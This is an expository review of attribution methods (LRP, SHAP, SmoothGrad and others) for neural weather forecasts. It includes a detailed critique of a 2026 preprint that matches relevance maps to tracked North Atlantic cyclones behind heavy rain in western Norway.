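Bommer and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one to identify the decade from a map of one simulated year's average temperatures. For the year 2068, they compared plain LRP with DeepSHAP, which estimates an input's average effect over many combinations of the other inputs. The two methods agreed on Australia and the Antarctic, but in other places the temperatures were evidence for the decade according to one method and against it according to the other. The methods also differed on a patch of the North Atlantic that cools as the rest of the world warms, which earlier work had identified as important to this kind of network.

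One way to settle such disputes is to construct a problem with a known answer. In 2022, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes invented a function that calculates a separate number from the sea-surface temperature at each ocean point and adds the numbers up, so each point's true contribution to the total is its own number. They trained a network to imitate the function almost perfectly and compared its relevance maps with the true contributions.

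Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*. The gradient alone had practically no correlation with the true shares, which makes sense because it measures sensitivity. Input times gradient did at least as well as every other method, and integrated gradients and plain LRP performed nearly or exactly the same. The α1β0 rule failed because it lost the sign of the shares.

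This is good evidence against using α1β0 to measure contributions. It is weaker evidence in favour of the methods that scored best, since a function that adds up separate points suits methods that divide an output among separate points. Real weather depends on combinations, such as low pressure in one place and high pressure in another.

Bommer and colleagues doubt that a true map exists for a real network at all, and propose scoring each method on several properties instead. They express every score as an improvement over a random map:

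S = (q − q_random) / (1 − q_random)

for properties where a perfect score is 1. Faithfulness is one of the properties. Another is localisation, which measures how well the map's highest values fall inside a region that the researcher expects to matter. A third is randomisation, which measures whether the map changes when someone disturbs the network's weights or asks for an explanation of a different output.

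On the fully connected network, the α-β rule had the best localisation of any method and the worst randomisation. Its maps agreed best with the scientists' expectations but changed least when the network changed. This pattern is not general, since all the localisation scores were low and the same rule came second to last on the convolutional network. Still, it is a reason not to choose a method because its maps look right, as a map may match a meteorologist's expectations for reasons that have little to do with the network.

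Bommer and colleagues recommend plain LRP for their own case, preferably alongside a gradient-based method. Their networks were small even by 2024 standards, and researchers have since applied several of the same tests to full forecast models.

### Maps that hardly depend on the later layers

Sixt and colleagues worked out mathematically why α1β0 maps react weakly. The rule passes on only positive fractions of relevance, so each layer acts like a round of averaging.

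Suppose two units each pass relevance to two units below. Unit A sends 70% to the left and 30% to the right, while unit B sends 40% to the left and 60% to the right. The left unit then receives 70% of the relevance if it all starts at A and 40% if it all starts at B. After a second layer with the same fractions, the left unit's shares are 61% and 52%. After a third they are 58% and 56%, so the starting point now makes little difference.

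Sixt and colleagues proved that a long enough chain of such layers converges, under fairly mild conditions, to one fixed pattern. The layers nearest the output can then change only the map's overall size or sign. In VGG-16, an image network from 2014, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph were practically identical. The commonly used setting α = 2, β = 1 still converged, even though it allows negative shares. Much larger values avoided the problem but gave noisy maps.

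This could be serious for a weather classifier. In the Bergen network, the seven lead times share all weights except the last set. If a map barely depends on that last set, the maps for rain today and rain in six days will look alike, however differently the network treats them. The effect should be weaker than in VGG-16, because the Bergen network has only six layers with weights and convolutions mix relevance more slowly than fully connected layers. An easy check is to compare the maps for two lead times from the same day.

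The best-known test of this kind, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces a network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer. The forecasts become worthless, so a map that explains them should change too. However, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) cites work by Binder and colleagues, who showed that randomising from the last layer tends to preserve the scale of activity in earlier layers. Strongly active units continue to dominate the map, so some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is to be expected.

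Zheng and colleagues also argue that an α1β0 map shows the input information that passes through the network's active units, and that it is wrong to read the map as a score for each input. This would explain why the maps do well in tests that delete the highlighted points, yet hardly change when researchers randomize the weights.

But they also prove that in a network with one hidden layer, many units and random weights, the map is approximately a copy of the input. A deep cyclone in the input will therefore appear in the map, even though the network has learned nothing. Before treating a storm-shaped α1β0 map as evidence of what a network learned, a researcher should compute the same map for an untrained network. If the untrained network's maps highlight storms just as often, the highlighting is evidence only of the weather in the input.

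### Neighbouring grid points that carry the same information

Pressure at one grid point is a good predictor of pressure at the next, so a network can rely on either point and forecast equally well. Krell and colleagues measured how this affects relevance maps, using the kind of test Mamalakis and colleagues had devised, in which the answer is known.

The researchers took the real correlations between sea-surface temperatures at 460 ocean points and strengthened them in steps to give nine levels of correlation. At each level, they generated sets of between 1,000 and a million artificial maps. They trained ten networks on each set, identical except for their random starting weights, for a total of 360 networks.

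Stronger correlation made the agreement between the relevance maps and the true shares vary more, but did not reduce it on average. Some relevance maps were close to the true shares and others were far off, although the networks were about equally accurate. With a million training maps, this variation almost disappeared because the networks had enough examples to learn the true function.

ERA5 has only about 31,000 days from 1940 to 2025, and successive days resemble each other. A network trained on daily weather maps therefore has a training set in the size range where Krell and colleagues found that relevance maps can vary considerably.

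Two results suggest that the variation came from the networks rather than the attribution methods. Faithfulness scores stayed roughly level as correlation increased, so the maps still described their own networks about as well. Krell and colleagues also calculated the share for a block of points in two ways, by treating the block as a single input from the start and by adding up the shares of its separate points. The results were nearly identical, which would be unlikely if correlation were distorting the attributions. Each network had learned a different way to solve the problem, and its map was broadly right about that network.

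They suggest using blocks of points instead of single points. Two-by-two blocks brought the maps much closer to the true shares and to each other, because most of the differences were between immediate neighbours. On the Bergen grid, such a block would be 234 km wide, which is still small compared with a cyclone. They also recommend training several networks and comparing their maps, since maps that matched each other tended to match the true shares.

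Blocks don't help when the correlated points are far apart. Low pressure near Iceland, for example, often occurs with high pressure further south, and a network might use either. In an earlier study of FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, Krell and others found that different ways of grouping the inputs could lead to opposite descriptions of the same model. The 2025 results come from fully connected networks and a simple additive function, and the researchers warn that convolutional networks may behave differently.

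### Traces of the network's design

Some patterns in a relevance map come from how a network divides up its input. The Bergen group encountered this before its 2026 study, when it trained networks of three designs to forecast heavy rain in Western Norway from maps of the eastward wind. The designs were a convolutional network with pooling, a convolutional network without pooling whose filters moved two grid points at a time, and a transformer that split the map into patches of four by four points. The group then computed integrated gradients for each.

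All three designs highlighted broadly similar regions, which is encouraging. But the maps from the network without pooling showed the shape of its filters, and the transformer's maps showed its square patches. The group concluded that the maps depended heavily on the network's design and called for caution in interpreting them.

Filters can leave a pattern in a relevance map. When a three-by-three filter moves two points at a time, it covers some grid points four times, some twice and some only once. Points covered more often have more routes to the output, so the gradient can be larger there even if the weather is the same. In a transformer, the first layer has a separate weight for each position inside a patch and uses the same set of weights for every patch, so any unevenness in them repeats across the map.

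Averaging over many days makes these filter marks clearer, because they stay at the same grid points while storms move and blur. Someone who saw only the average map could mistake them for evidence that the model relies on certain places. Comparing different model designs is a better check, because they are unlikely to share the same marks. Another is to shift the input weather by one grid point and see whether the marks move with it.

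### Maps that move when noise is added

SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the input. This cancels the errors if the noise only makes each value in a map a little too high or too low. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* that in a weather model, the noise moves the highlighted area.

They tested a regional model for France that meteorologists had checked, with 2.5 km grid spacing and one-hour steps. The output was the average rain in a box around Paris, and the map showed its gradient with respect to the eastward wind at 250 hPa. They added random noise to this wind field and tracked the centre of the map. At moderate noise levels, the forecast error grew by less than 1%, but the centre moved by 10 to 15 km on average, and the highest point often jumped further. After five forecast steps,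 the displacement reached about 115 km.

Max pooling is one reason noise in the input can change a relevance map while hardly changing the forecast. The gradient returns only to the point with the largest value in a block, so if noise makes a neighbouring point slightly larger, the gradient moves to that neighbour. Noise can also activate units that were at zero, which opens new routes for the gradient. In transformers, it can change which parts of the input exchange information.

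A shift of 10 to 15 km is trivial next to a cyclone 1,000 km across, but the pooling explanation suggests that the shift may scale with the grid spacing. If so, the four to six points on the French grid would correspond to roughly 470 to 700 km on the Bergen grid, enough to move a patch from one side of a storm to the other or out of it altogether. The figure may not carry over, since the networks and tasks are different, but the shift on the Bergen grid would be worth measuring.

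Essafouri and colleagues replace SmoothGrad's ordinary average of the noisy maps with a Wasserstein barycentre. If each map is a pile of sand, the barycentre is the pile that takes the least total effort to rearrange into each of the others, where effort grows with the square of the distance the sand moves. If one noisy map has a peak at 10 km and another at 20 km, SmoothGrad produces two half-sized peaks, while the barycentre has a single peak at 15 km.

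The new maps are far more stable than SmoothGrad's but hardly more faithful. At one step, a measure of how much the pattern changes under small disturbances fell by a factor of about 21. At five steps, the deletion score was 0.762, compared with 0.757 for SmoothGrad, and this difference is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.017.

For storms, the barycentre can also put the peak relevance in the wrong place. If half of the noisy maps highlight a low near Ireland and the other half highlight a low near Portugal, the barycentre can place the peak in the sea between them, where there may be no low. It also discards the sign of the gradient, although a second version restores the sign by multiplying the barycentre by the original gradient.

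The noise is unrealistic. For their main comparison, Essafouri and colleagues drew it independently at every grid point, with a standard deviation of 20% of the field's range. If the wind varies by 60 metres per second across the map, the noise has a standard deviation of 12 metres per second and is unrelated to the noise 2.5 km away. Real uncertainty about the wind varies more smoothly and is consistent with the physics of the air. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and propose using physically consistent disturbances next, but it is not yet known how much those would change the relevance maps.

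### Shortcuts that nobody has thought of

Relevance maps are most helpful when a shortcut occupies a recognisable place. In one of the Korean cases, a band of rain was moving in from the west and the highest shares of relevance lay along the edge of the radar's range, which is easy to recognise as odd. Kim and colleagues attributed this to rain arriving from beyond the radar's view and treated it as an artefact.

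They also averaged the maps of 75 cases and found that the network used information only from within about 150 km of each point. Rain moving at 60 km an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so they suspect that forecasts from three hours onwards are partly guesswork. The network's score for heavy rain fell from 0.60 at one hour to 0.13 at six. It still has longitude, latitude and date as inputs for the longer forecasts, so those would be a sensible place to look for a geographic shortcut.

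A seasonal shortcut is much harder to see because signs of the season are spread across the whole map. Suppose half of a rain score in the Bergen network came from one storm and half from the season. The network has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 input values, and a storm covering 9 × 9 grid points would take up 243 of them. If the seasonal half were spread evenly over the rest, each value inside the storm would have a share about 200 times as large as each value outside it, so the map would look blank outside the storm. A researcher who looked only at the brightest patch would miss the seasonal half, but adding up all the shares outside the storm would reveal it.

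Correlated features make relevance maps even harder to interpret. Krell and colleagues point out that a network may rely on a feature that merely accompanies the true cause, in which case even a perfectly accurate map will give the true cause very little relevance. The map doesn't show that the feature is a substitute, so the reader has to recognise this independently.

A 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers methods whose shares add up to the output, such as SHAP and, in many networks, input times gradient. It shows that predictions from these shares about how a network would respond to a different input may be no better than random guesses. The two-input network gave a mild example, since plain LRP assigned 6 to a low whose removal lowered the output by only 3. The theorem therefore applies to using such shares to predict whether a forecast would change if the storm weakened or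 took another path. The reliable way to find out is to change the storm and run the network again.

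## Matching relevance maps to tracked storms

Guillaume-Castel and colleagues computed relevance maps for their rain network using unaltered weather, then checked for each prediction whether the strongest relevance lay near a cyclone that a separate algorithm had located. They posted the study for open review on 29 June 2026. Two anonymous referees commented in August, and the team replied on 25 September. No revised version had appeared by October 2026, so the June results are still current.

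### Data and training

The weather maps and the rainfall come from ERA5 for 1979 to 2024, about 16,800 days. The rainfall is the daily average over Vestland, Rogaland and Møre og Romsdal, three counties where wet days tend to coincide. The wettest 5% of days (840) count as heavy-rain days. ERA5 tends to underestimate heavy rain over mountains, but the team only needed to know whether a day was unusually wet, and ERA5's rain is at least consistent with the winds and pressure on the maps.

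The team trained the network on data from 1979–2008, used 2009–2016 to choose settings such as the number of filters, and kept 2017–2024 for the final test. Splitting by date keeps near-copies of the training days out of the test data.

The input maps show sea-level pressure and low-level wind but no moisture, upper-level wind or terrain, all of which affect rain in Norway. The team acknowledges that this choice steers the network towards cyclones, since it has few other weather features to use. Replacing sea-level pressure with 500 hPa geopotential height gave similar results.

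The maps use a polar stereographic projection, a view from above the North Pole that preserves small shapes. A round cyclone stays round anywhere on the map, whereas a latitude–longitude grid would stretch it sideways near the pole. This suits the filters, which use the same weights everywhere, but the wind fields are less suitable because the direction of east on the map varies with location. East points right near Greenwich but slants downwards by about 50 degrees near Newfoundland. The preprint does not mention rotating the wind components to match the grid. If the team did not do this, the same cyclone produces a different pattern in the two wind fields near Newfoundland than near Norway, so the wind patterns could contain some information about location that the filters can use.

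Only one day in twenty has heavy rain, so a network can achieve a low training loss by giving every day a small probability. To discourage this, Guillaume-Castel and colleagues made errors on heavy-rain days count 19 times as much as errors on other days. The weighting also inflates the network's probabilities. If the true chance of heavy rain is p, the output q that minimises the weighted loss is

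q = 19p / (19p + 1 − p)

A day with the ordinary 5% chance should therefore get an output of 50%, and an output of 85% corresponds to a true chance of about 23%.

The team also softened the labels. Days below the 75th percentile of rainfall are labelled 0, and the label rises smoothly to 1 between the 75th and 95th percentiles. Training therefore treats a day with 23 mm, just under the limit of 23.2 mm, almost as a heavy-rain day. This raises the network's outputs a little further. Neither change makes its probabilities useless, but a high output does not by itself mean that heavy rain is very likely.

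### The precision–recall score

To turn probabilities into warnings, a forecaster flags every day on which the output exceeds some limit. Precision is the share of flagged days that did have heavy rain, and recall is the share of heavy-rain days that the forecaster flagged:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

Lowering the limit raises recall but usually lowers precision. The precision–recall curve plots one against the other for every possible limit, and the score is the area under the curve.

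Suppose that two days out of ten have heavy rain, and that the network gives them its highest and third-highest outputs. A limit that catches only the first has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. To catch both, the forecaster has to flag three days, which gives a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. A common way to calculate the area is to multiply each gain in recall by the precision at that point:

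0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83

The score depends only on how the network ranks the days, so the inflated probabilities don't affect it. You can read it as the average precision over all levels of recall. A constant forecast, which meteorologists call climatology, scores 0.05, which is the frequency of heavy rain.

The Bergen network scored 0.60 for same-day rain, meaning that on average six out of ten flagged days had heavy rain. Its score fell to 0.15 three days ahead and to 0.11 at six days, where it raised about eight false alarms for every hit. Persistence, the baseline that repeats the current day's outcome, scored slightly above 0.1 for the next day and around 0.06 after that. The network beat both baselines at every lead time, but from three days onwards the forecasts its relevance maps explain are fairly weak.

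Guillaume-Castel and colleagues compare their same-day score of 0.60 with 0.42, the best result for a similar network in Denmark. The Danish events were rarer, at 13 days a year compared with 18, which lowers the score of an uninformed forecast to about 0.036. Each network scored roughly 12 times what an uninformed forecast would score on its own data, so the gap between them is probably weak evidence of which is better.

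### How an algorithm finds and follows a cyclone

The team located the storms using an existing catalogue of cyclones in ERA5. *Definition, detection, and tracking of persistent structures in atmospheric flows* (von Lindheim, Harikrishnan and colleagues, 2021) divides such a task into two parts. The researcher chooses a physical feature that distinguishes the structure from its surroundings, and then a rule for deciding whether the structure persists from one moment to the next.

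The catalogue follows the Melbourne algorithm, which Murray and Simmonds (1991), in *A numerical scheme for tracking cyclone centres from digital data. Part I*, developed mainly with southern-hemisphere cyclones in mind. Its feature is the Laplacian of sea-level pressure, which measures how far the pressure at a point dips below its surroundings. On a grid with spacing d, it is approximately

∇²p ≈ (p_north + p_south + p_east + p_west − 4p) / d²

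If the pressure is 975 hPa at a point and 985 at all four neighbours, the top of the fraction is (4 × 985) − (4 × 975) = 40. If the pressure slopes evenly, with 995 to the west, 975 to the east and 985 at the other three points, the top is zero. The algorithm looks for places where the Laplacian peaks.

Guillaume-Castel and colleagues describe these peaks as pressure minima, which they usually are, but not always. For example, along a line of points with pressures of 1,000, 990, 986 and 984 hPa, the pressure curve bends most sharply at the second point, although the pressure keeps falling beyond it. Such open lows have no closed pressure contour around them, and only some trackers accept them.

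The algorithm then joins the centres on successive maps into tracks. It uses each cyclone's previous movement to predict its next position, then looks for a newly detected centre nearby. If a low moved 200 km east between the last two maps, the search starts 200 km further east. The version used for the Bergen catalogue makes this prediction with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from imprecise measurements.

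Over the 46 years, the catalogue contains about 80,000 lows in the area of the network's input map, and an average of 17 are present on any day. The two figures are consistent if a low lasts about three and a half days on average.

### From a relevance map to a matched cyclone

For each heavy-rain day, the team explained seven of the network's predictions, one made from that day's weather and one from the weather on each of the six days before. This gave 840 × 7 = 5,880 relevance maps. They computed the maps with LRP, using the α1β0 rule in the convolutional layers and the epsilon rule in the final layers. Integrated gradients highlighted similar areas, but its maps were much noisier.

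They included every heavy-rain day, whatever probability the network had given it. They reasoned that a cyclone can raise the probability without pushing it past the warning threshold, so a missed event can still show that the network detected the storm. They did not analyse days without heavy rain, even when the network gave those days a high probability.

Each map first gets a common scale. If R is the relevance of one input value, its normalised relevance is

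r = R / Σ max(0, R)

where the sum runs over all cells and all three fields. The positive values then add up to 100%. This makes the maps comparable, but it also removes any sign of how strongly the network favoured heavy rain. A map for an output of 10% can look as emphatic as one for an output of 90%.

The method then adds the three fields to get one value per cell and keeps only cells with more than 0.1% of the total relevance. If relevance were spread evenly over the 16,384 cells, each would have 0.006%, so the threshold is about 16 times the even share. At most 1,000 cells, or 6% of the map, can pass it. Touching cells that pass form a relevance patch.

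A patch matches a cyclone if any of its cells lies within 500 km of the cyclone's centre on the day of the input map. A circle of that radius covers about 57 cells. Because one cell is enough, a long patch can match a cyclone at one end while most of its relevance lies elsewhere.

Large patches can touch several cyclones, so the team splits them using watershed segmentation. The procedure assigns each cell its distance to the patch's edge, which is high in the middle of a broad area and low in a narrow neck. It then inverts these values, treats them as terrain, and floods the terrain from its lowest points, drawing a boundary where water from two basins meets. Two round areas joined by a thin bridge therefore separate at the bridge. The split depends only on the patch's shape, not on where the cyclones are.

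If a piece still touches several cyclones, the team matches it to the one whose 500 km circle overlaps it most. It then merges pieces matched to the same cyclone back together. The team adds up the relevance in each resulting patch, discards any patch with less than 10% of the total, and assigns the prediction to the cyclone matched to the patch with the most relevance. A patch that exactly filled a 500 km circle would need to average about 0.17% of the total relevance per cell to be kept.

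A prediction can have no matching cyclone because its relevance is too scattered to form a patch of 10%, or because its patches lie too far from any storm. Scattered relevance could come from a seasonal signal or many weak precursors, whereas a strong patch far from any cyclone suggests that the model relies on some other weather feature or on a place. The preprint does not report how many predictions fall into each group. It also does not make clear whether a weaker patch can count as a match when the strongest one has no cyclone nearby, which would raise the association rate.

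Relevance seems to be concentrated in most cases. In *A convolutional network learns about the North Atlantic storm track*, a conference abstract from earlier in the year, Guillaume-Castel, Sobolowski and Li (2026) report that one to three patches dominated the map in more than 90% of cases. They used a different matching rule there, which required the cyclone and the patch to overlap, and found that cyclones contributed in about 95% of heavy-rain events.

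The preprint illustrates the method with heavy rain on 14 August 2005. Six days earlier, the map already showed a low with a central pressure of 987 hPa. By three days before the rain, it had deepened to 968 hPa, and the strongest relevance had stayed close to its path. The network's outputs over those four days were between 84 and 88%.

This example is clear but favourable, because few of the cyclones that bring heavy rain exist six days ahead. The network also trained on data from 2005, so it may have partly memorised the event. After correcting for the weighting alone, the outputs correspond to true chances of about 22 to 28%, still four to six times the average rate.

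### How much depends on the tracker

The matching uses the catalogue as a record of where the cyclones were, but meteorologists have no agreed definition of a cyclone. Walker, Mitchell and Seviour (2020) warn in *The numerous approaches to tracking extratropical cyclones and the challenges they present* that different trackers can lead to contradictory conclusions.

The most thorough comparison of cyclone-tracking algorithms, *IMILAST* (Neu, Akperov and colleagues, 2013), ran 15 of them on the same 20 years of reanalysis. The algorithms found between about 6,000 and 21,000 cyclone tracks for northern winters, and between 5,000 and 28,000 for summers. Two algorithms typically agreed on 50 to 70% of the tracks found by whichever had found fewer.

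Even two versions of the Melbourne algorithm, which shared a basic method but differed in later updates and settings, agreed on only 60% of winter tracks and 38% of summer tracks. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from an algorithm's name which weak lows its catalogue includes.

Most of the disagreement concerned shallow and short-lived lows. Counts of deep cyclones were much closer, apart from two outliers, and rose and fell together from year to year. Neu and colleagues also examined two violent storms. During the intense phase of one that hit southern Australia in 1994, the algorithms' positions for the centre were within about 300 km of each other. For Storm Klaus, which struck France and Spain in January 2009, the algorithms agreed well while the storm was deepening, but many missed its first day. They diverged again over the Mediterranean, where the storm had two pressure minima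 and the algorithms did not all follow the same one.

Guillaume-Castel and colleagues argue that the choice of tracker should make little difference, since they mainly need each cyclone's position and strength. They cite *The sensitivity of characteristics of cyclone activity to identification procedures* (Rudeva, Gulev and colleagues, 2014), which found that average central pressure and deepening rate hardly depended on details of the tracking procedure. This finding supports their argument in the case of the deep Atlantic storms that matter most in Norway. If two trackers placed a storm's centre 300 km apart, a matching radius of 500 km would often still give the same match.

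In the same study, Rudeva and colleagues removed the first 12 hours of every track to imitate a tracker that detects cyclones late. The number of cyclones fell by up to 40% over the oceans and 80% over the continents. At long lead times, whether a patch matches a cyclone may therefore depend on how early the tracker detects a weak low.

A catalogue with more lows also gives each patch more chances to match one. *An assessment of three automatic depression tracking schemes* compared the schemes over one month and found that the Murray and Simmonds scheme detected more lows and tracks than the other two. Repeating the Bergen analysis with a stricter tracker would show how much of the association rate depends on weak systems.

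Guillaume-Castel and colleagues suggest extending the method to the global forecasters Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and the AIFS, probably with gradient-based attribution in place of LRP. A tracker should be able to find the storms in these models' output. Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, tracked more than 1,000 cyclones from the winter of 2023–24 in the forecasts of seven neural models. The tracks were about as accurate as those of ECMWF's physics-based model up to ten days ahead. The forecast storms were too weak, with errors in central pressure of more than 5 hPa by day ten, so a matching rule based on position would transfer more easily than one based on strength.

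### How often the predictions match

The association rate is high at short lead times and falls steadily up to a lead time of about four days. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates and the 840 events.

| Lead time | Association rate | Predictions with a matching cyclone |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 93% | about 780 |
| 1 day | 86% | about 720 |
| 2 days | 72% | about 605 |
| 3 days | 54% | about 455 |
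| 4 days | 37% | about 310 |
| 5 days | 30% | about 250 |
| 6 days | 34% | about 285 |

Over all lead times, about 58% of the 5,880 predictions match a cyclone. The small rise from five to six days could be chance.

A low association rate at long lead times is not necessarily a fault, because a patch can't match a cyclone that hasn't formed. To see what rate to expect, Guillaume-Castel and colleagues traced the cyclones that matched the same-day predictions back in time and counted how many already existed one day earlier, two days earlier and so on. That count falls much as the association rate does. They conclude that the network generally responds to the cyclone that will bring the rain once that cyclone exists.

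The association rate is somewhat higher than the count of existing cyclones, though, so some predictions must match a different cyclone from the one on the day of the rain. The team suggests that the two may be related. For example, an older low may help produce the one that reaches Norway, or the tracker may have split a single storm into two. The second referee considered the gap relatively large and asked whether those predictions were correct.

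The match between relevance and cyclones also weakens much more slowly with lead time than forecast skill does. Three days ahead, the association rate is still more than half of its same-day value, while the network's score has fallen from 0.60 to 0.15. A cyclone in mid-Atlantic may attract most of the relevance even though the network can barely predict whether it will reach Norway. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues attribute the loss of skill mainly to the lack of mature cyclones at longer lead times. The conditions in which cyclones develop vary more than mature cyclones do and form less compact patterns.

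The rates cover all 46 years, 30 of which were used for training. If heavy rain was about equally common throughout, roughly 550 of the 840 events were in the training data. The precision–recall scores come from only the eight test years. The preprint does not give a separate association rate for those years, which would show whether the network also uses cyclones in weather outside its training data.

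### Relevance within the storm

A patch within 500 km of a cyclone could still reflect something other than the cyclone, so the team looked at where the relevance lay inside the storm. For every prediction with a match, they cut out the area around the cyclone and rotated it so that the storm's direction of travel pointed to the right. This lined up storms that were heading in different directions. They then averaged the results to produce a composite of the typical storm and the relevance around it.

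For sea-level pressure, relevance peaks at the centre, where the pressure is lowest, and drops off over a distance that matches the size of a typical cyclone. For wind, relevance is weak at the centre and strongest in the zone of strong winds about 500 km out, mainly ahead of the storm and to the right of its path.

The composites include only predictions that had already matched a cyclone, so they are bound to show some relevance near the storm. That selection does not explain why relevance for pressure and wind peaks in different places, each where the physical signal is strongest. These separate peaks are better evidence than the match alone that the network responds to features of the storm, although α1β0 maps can also reproduce strong features of the input.

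Averaging also hides differences between individual storms. If half the storms had their wind relevance in front and the other half behind, the composite would show relevance in both areas, although no single storm did. The team's method can assess individual predictions, but the team's evidence about the structure within storms comes from the average.

### Strength and position

The cyclones that match predictions are much deeper than most. Their median central pressure is 969 hPa, and 90% have pressures between 945 and 991 hPa. For all tracked cyclones, the median is 997 hPa, and 90% have pressures between 966 and 1,015 hPa.

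Deeper cyclones on an input map are also more likely to match. According to the preprint's text, lows between 960 and 970 hPa match about 18% of the time, and those below 940 hPa match more than half the time. The chart appears to show 27% for the first group, but the match rate still rises with depth.

Heavy rain in Norway usually does come from strong cyclones, so a physically sensible network should show this pattern. But part of the difference probably comes from the comparison group, which includes shallow lows over Asia and the Mediterranean and lows from every season, while winter cyclones are generally deeper. Comparing only Atlantic cyclones from the same time of year would give a fairer estimate of how much extra weight the network gives to strong ones. The team also notes that a storm's path matters as well as its strength.

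Guillaume-Castel and colleagues divided the map into six sectors and counted the matching cyclones in each. On the day of the rain, about 650 are in the European sector, mostly just off the Norwegian coast, and about 150 are in the East Atlantic near Iceland. One day before the rain, the European count is about 250, and most of the matching cyclones are in the East Atlantic. Two days before, only about 50 are in Europe. The West Atlantic count peaks three days before the rain, at just under half the East Atlantic count.

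One would expect this upstream shift if the network followed storms along the track. The team compared the shift with the earlier positions of the same-day cyclones, and the counts in each sector largely agree. Relying on a single fixed region off Norway would not produce this pattern, though relying on a separate fixed region for each lead time could.

Four days before the rain, around 100 of the matching cyclones are in Europe, around 100 are in the East Atlantic, and about 50 are in the West Atlantic. The European count is about twice as high as it was two days before the rain. Few of the European cyclones can be the storms that later brought the rain, because a cyclone already near Norway will normally have moved far to the east four days later.

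A plausible physical explanation is that Atlantic storms often arrive in series, so a low near Norway today can indicate a strong westerly flow that will bring another storm within the week. The same count would also result if the network had learned that low pressure off Norway makes rain more likely for the next several days, or that it indicates the wet season.

The comparison with the storms' earlier positions can't show whether the predictions match the right cyclones, because it uses totals. If 100 predictions match the wrong cyclone in the East Atlantic while the right cyclones are also in the East Atlantic, the totals still agree. The catalogue gives each cyclone its own track, so the team could count how often a prediction two, three or four days ahead matches the same cyclone as on the day of the rain. The preprint shows this for the storm of August 2005 but gives no figure for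 all 840 events.

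## What a match with a storm does and does not prove

Guillaume-Castel and colleagues conclude that their network relies on "the correct weather features, not just the correct geographical regions". Elsewhere in the preprint they are more careful. They write that the method finds only a statistical alignment between relevance and cyclones, not a causal link, and that its results are an indication rather than a definitive answer. Getting from the alignment to the conclusion takes several steps:

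1. On heavy-rain days and in the days before them, the strongest relevance usually lies near a tracked cyclone.
2. Coincidence would not produce so many matches, and neither would the fact that heavy rain and cyclones near Norway go together.
3. A network that read the weather in fixed regions would not produce the same matches, or the same upstream shift at longer lead times.
4. A match means that the cyclone accounts for much of the prediction.
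5. The matches reflect rules that also work in new years, not remembered training days or the season.

If all five steps hold, the network uses cyclones rather than places. The association rates support the first step for lead times of up to about three days. The June preprint only partly tests the other four, so most of the estimates and examples that follow are rough inferences from its published figures, not its findings.

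### Matches by coincidence

An average input map contains 17 cyclones, and a patch matches if any of its cells lies within 500 km of a cyclone's centre. The map is about 15,000 km on each side, with an area of 224 million square kilometres. Seventeen circles of 500 km radius cover about 13 million square kilometres, so a single cell placed at random would match about 6% of the time.

Patches are larger than a cell, which makes coincidence more likely. A round patch with a radius of 500 km comes within range of any cyclone up to 1,000 km from its middle. Circles of that size around 17 cyclones would cover about 24% of the map if they never overlapped. For a round patch of radius r km on a map of area A, the average number of cyclones within range is

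λ = 17 × π(500 + r)² / A

If the cyclones lie at random, the chance of having at least one in range is 1 − e^(−λ), which allows for overlaps.

| Radius of the patch | Cells in the patch | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Single cell | 1 | 6% |
| 500 km | 57 | 21% |
| 1,000 km | 230 | 41% |
| 1,500 km | 516 | 61% |

The preprint doesn't report how large the patches are. Cyclones are also concentrated along the storm track, where most of the relevance lies. If the North Atlantic has twice the average density of cyclones, the chance that a patch of 500 km radius matches one by coincidence rises from 21% to 38%. The preprint's wording also doesn't rule out counting a weaker patch when the strongest has no cyclone nearby. If weaker patches count, the chance that at least one of three such patches matches by coincidence is about 51%, even at average density.

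To see how much this matters, suppose that a share t of the predictions depend on a cyclone and always match, while the rest match by coincidence at a rate c. The observed rate m is then t + (1 − t)c, so

t = (m − c) / (1 − c)

With c at 21%, the same-day rate falls from 93% to 91%, the three-day rate from 54% to 42%, and the five-day rate from 30% to 11%. With c at 38%, the same-day rate is still 89%, but the three-day rate drops to 26% and the five-day rate falls below zero. That is impossible, so 38% must be too high for those maps, perhaps because many of them have no patch strong enough to count. Coincidence can't explain the same-day matches, but it could explain most of the matches from four days onwards.

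Coincidence could also explain why there were more matches than rain-bringing cyclones that already existed. In the open discussion of *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones as predictors*, the second referee's review of 13 August 2026 asked whether some of these matches were "just coincidence". If the cyclone already exists in 15% of cases five days ahead and the network always responds to it, coincidental matches in 21% of the remaining cases would add 18 points, for a total of 33%, compared with the observed 30%.

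The strength of the matched cyclones is the best evidence against coincidence. Across all lead times, about 3,400 of the roughly 100,000 appearances of a low on the maps are matches, or 3.4%. For the deepest lows in the preprint's chart, the figure is 91%. More than half of all tracked cyclones have a central pressure above 991 hPa, and so would more than half of any matches drawn at random from the catalogue. Only 5% of the matched cyclones do, so random draws can make up at most about a tenth of the matches.

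But cyclones on the winter storm track are deeper than the catalogue average. A patch that always lay on the track could therefore match deep lows by coincidence, and the limit would not apply to it.

Researchers who study eye movements have a control for this problem. Their models produce maps that predict where people will look in a photograph. People tend to look near the centre, so a map that highlights the centre of every photograph scores well without any analysis of the picture. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes a score called shuffled AUC that corrects for this bias. It measures how well a map separates the points where people looked in one photograph from the points where they looked in others. Both sets cluster near the centre, so a centre-only map scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

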